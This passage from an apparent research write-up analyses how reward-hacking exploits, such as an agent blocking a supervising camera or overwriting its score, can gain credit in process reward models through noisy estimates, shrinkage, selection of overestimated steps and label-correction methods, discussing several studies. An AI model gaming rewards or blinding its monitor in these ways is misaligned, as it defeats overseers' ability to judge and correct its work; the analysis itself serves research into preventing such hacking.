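A predictor trained on thousands of similar steps averages out most of this error. Setup steps may be too rare for that, especially if the exploit is new. The estimate is then likely to miss a rare exploit with a large reward. In the earlier example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning 1,000 by overwriting the score added about 1 to the setup's value. But a sample of 100 setup episodes has a 90% chance of containing no exploit, so the estimated credit will usually be zero. If the sample does contain one, the estimate rises by about 10.

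Rare steps are also subject to shrinkage, which pulls their estimates towards an average. Many training methods have this effect because they discourage a network from fitting a few unusual examples closely. As a simple model, suppose the predictor acts as if it had already seen m episodes with the overall average return. After n real episodes with the setup, its estimate is

(n × setup mean + m × overall mean) / (n + m)

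Suppose m is 50 and the agent still fails so often that its overall average is 0.60. When q is 0.8, the push that blocks the camera has a mean of 1.54. After five such pushes, the push's estimate is only 0.69, below the honest route's 0.90. The estimate passes 0.90 at the 24th push and reaches 1.27 after 125.

Shrinkage protects here only because the overall average is low. If that average were 0.90, the same as the honest route, the push would have the higher estimate from the first example. If most episodes already contained exploits and the average were 1.50, shrinkage would raise the estimates of new setups. A setup with a true value of 0.63 would get an estimate of 1.42 after five episodes.

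### Steps that look better than they are

Training adds a further bias because it favours the steps with the highest estimates. A step can have a high estimate because it is good, or because its few recorded episodes happened to go well. Even if the errors in the estimates average to zero across all steps, they tend to be positive for the steps the agent chooses.

Suppose the agent knows ten different ways to block the camera, each with q = 0.25. Each is worth 0.83, which is less than the honest route. If the predictor has data from 25 episodes of each, a setup looks better than the honest route whenever eight or more of its episodes contain the exploit. The chance of this is 27% for any one setup, but 96% for at least one of the ten. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.00 on average. With 2,500 episodes of each, the chance that any of them looks better than the honest route would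 be practically zero.

Overestimated honest steps benefit in the same way, but common honest steps are less likely to be greatly overestimated because their estimates are more precise. The bias therefore favours rare steps, and shrinkage counteracts it.

Refitting the predictor on new episodes should correct the overestimate, because the chosen setup now appears often. But the agent practices with the camera blocked in the meantime. If q rises from 0.25 to above the break-even rate of 0.31 before the refit, the new data will show that the setup is better. A lucky sample can therefore start the refitting loop even when q is initially below the break-even rate.

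### Correcting noisy step labels

Researchers have mostly studied label noise in maths, where people can check whether each step is correct. *SCAN* traces most of the label errors to the limits of the model that completes the solutions, so collecting more completions from the same model won't remove them.

In the January 2026 study described earlier, Xie and colleagues tried to remove two kinds of error in the step labels. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects the mistake, and a right step gets a bad label if the model later makes one. They started with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, and labelled each step correct if any of eight completions reached the right answer. A second model then looked for successes in which a later step had corrected the one being labelled, and the researchers counted those as failures.

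They addressed the remaining errors while training the predictor. After an initial round, they compared the predictor's score for each step with the step's label. If the two differed by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score and trained again. They repeated this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. The average F1 score on it, which combines results on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the second model's check and 57.4 after the repeated training. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The original predictor gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final predictor gave it 35.8.

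The practical gain was smaller. Using the predictors to choose among eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% from taking the most common answer. Xie and colleagues didn't use their predictors in RL.

A corrected mistake is only partly like a setup step. In maths, the later correction undoes the mistake, and the final answer really is right. An exploit builds on its setup, so a model that detects corrections would find nothing to flag. Xie and colleagues could also measure their progress against human labels for each step, but a developer has no such labels for an exploit that nobody has noticed.

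Replacing labels with the predictor's own scores could even increase hacking credit. Suppose an exploit is the only way to succeed after a setup, each label records one completion, and the predictor has learned the true success rate. With a threshold of 0.3, the result depends on whether exploits are the exception or the rule:

- If q is 0.2, the successes differ from the prediction by 0.8, so 0.2 replaces them. The failures differ by only 0.2 and stay at 0. The average label falls from 0.20 to 0.04.
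- If q is 0.8, the failures become 0.8 and the successes stay at 1. The average label rises from 0.80 to 0.96.

The method treats the less common outcome as a mistake. This hides a rare exploit but gives a common one nearly full credit.

Filtering the data for reliable labels would probably have a similar effect. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 565,000 solutions to problems with images, using 16 completions to label each step. They found that steps labelled correct because of very few successful completions acted like flipped labels, adding noise to training but little information. They therefore favoured solutions that mixed right and wrong steps and had many successful completions behind their positive labels. For one of their two models, training on a tenth of the data chosen this way matched training on the full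 set. Under this rule, a setup step would count against its solution if one of its 16 completions ended in the exploit, but would count as reliable if 13 did.

### Noise in the approval itself

In the Camera Dropbox runs with noisy approval, Farquhar and colleagues added the noise to the ideal approval, not to the outcomes of training episodes. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε.

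At the highest noise level described, ε was 0.9, about equal to the total reward for the honest route. A wasted move that the agent has to reverse adds two steps and lowers the reward by 0.02. With errors this large, the approval would rank a useful move above a wasted one only about 51% of the time. This helps explain why noisier approval required a longer optimization horizon.

The agent avoided the exploit better with no approval than with this very noisy approval, which is harder to explain. Farquhar and colleagues take this result as support for their view that short-sighted optimization provides the safety and approval provides the competence. That view explains why removing approval doesn't cause exploits, but not why the agent avoids them less well with noisy approval than with none.

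A likely reason is that the agent selects overestimated steps. The paper's description suggests that each board kept the same error throughout training, so repeated visits didn't average the errors out. An agent with a longer horizon can choose among more future boards, and some boards with a blocked camera will have approval that is much too high. Without approval, there would be no such errors to attract the agent to those boards.

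A predictor fitted to many episodes would average out most independent errors in the outcome labels before they affected the agent's approval. But its estimates would also include the payoff from any exploits in the data, which the approval in these runs did not include.
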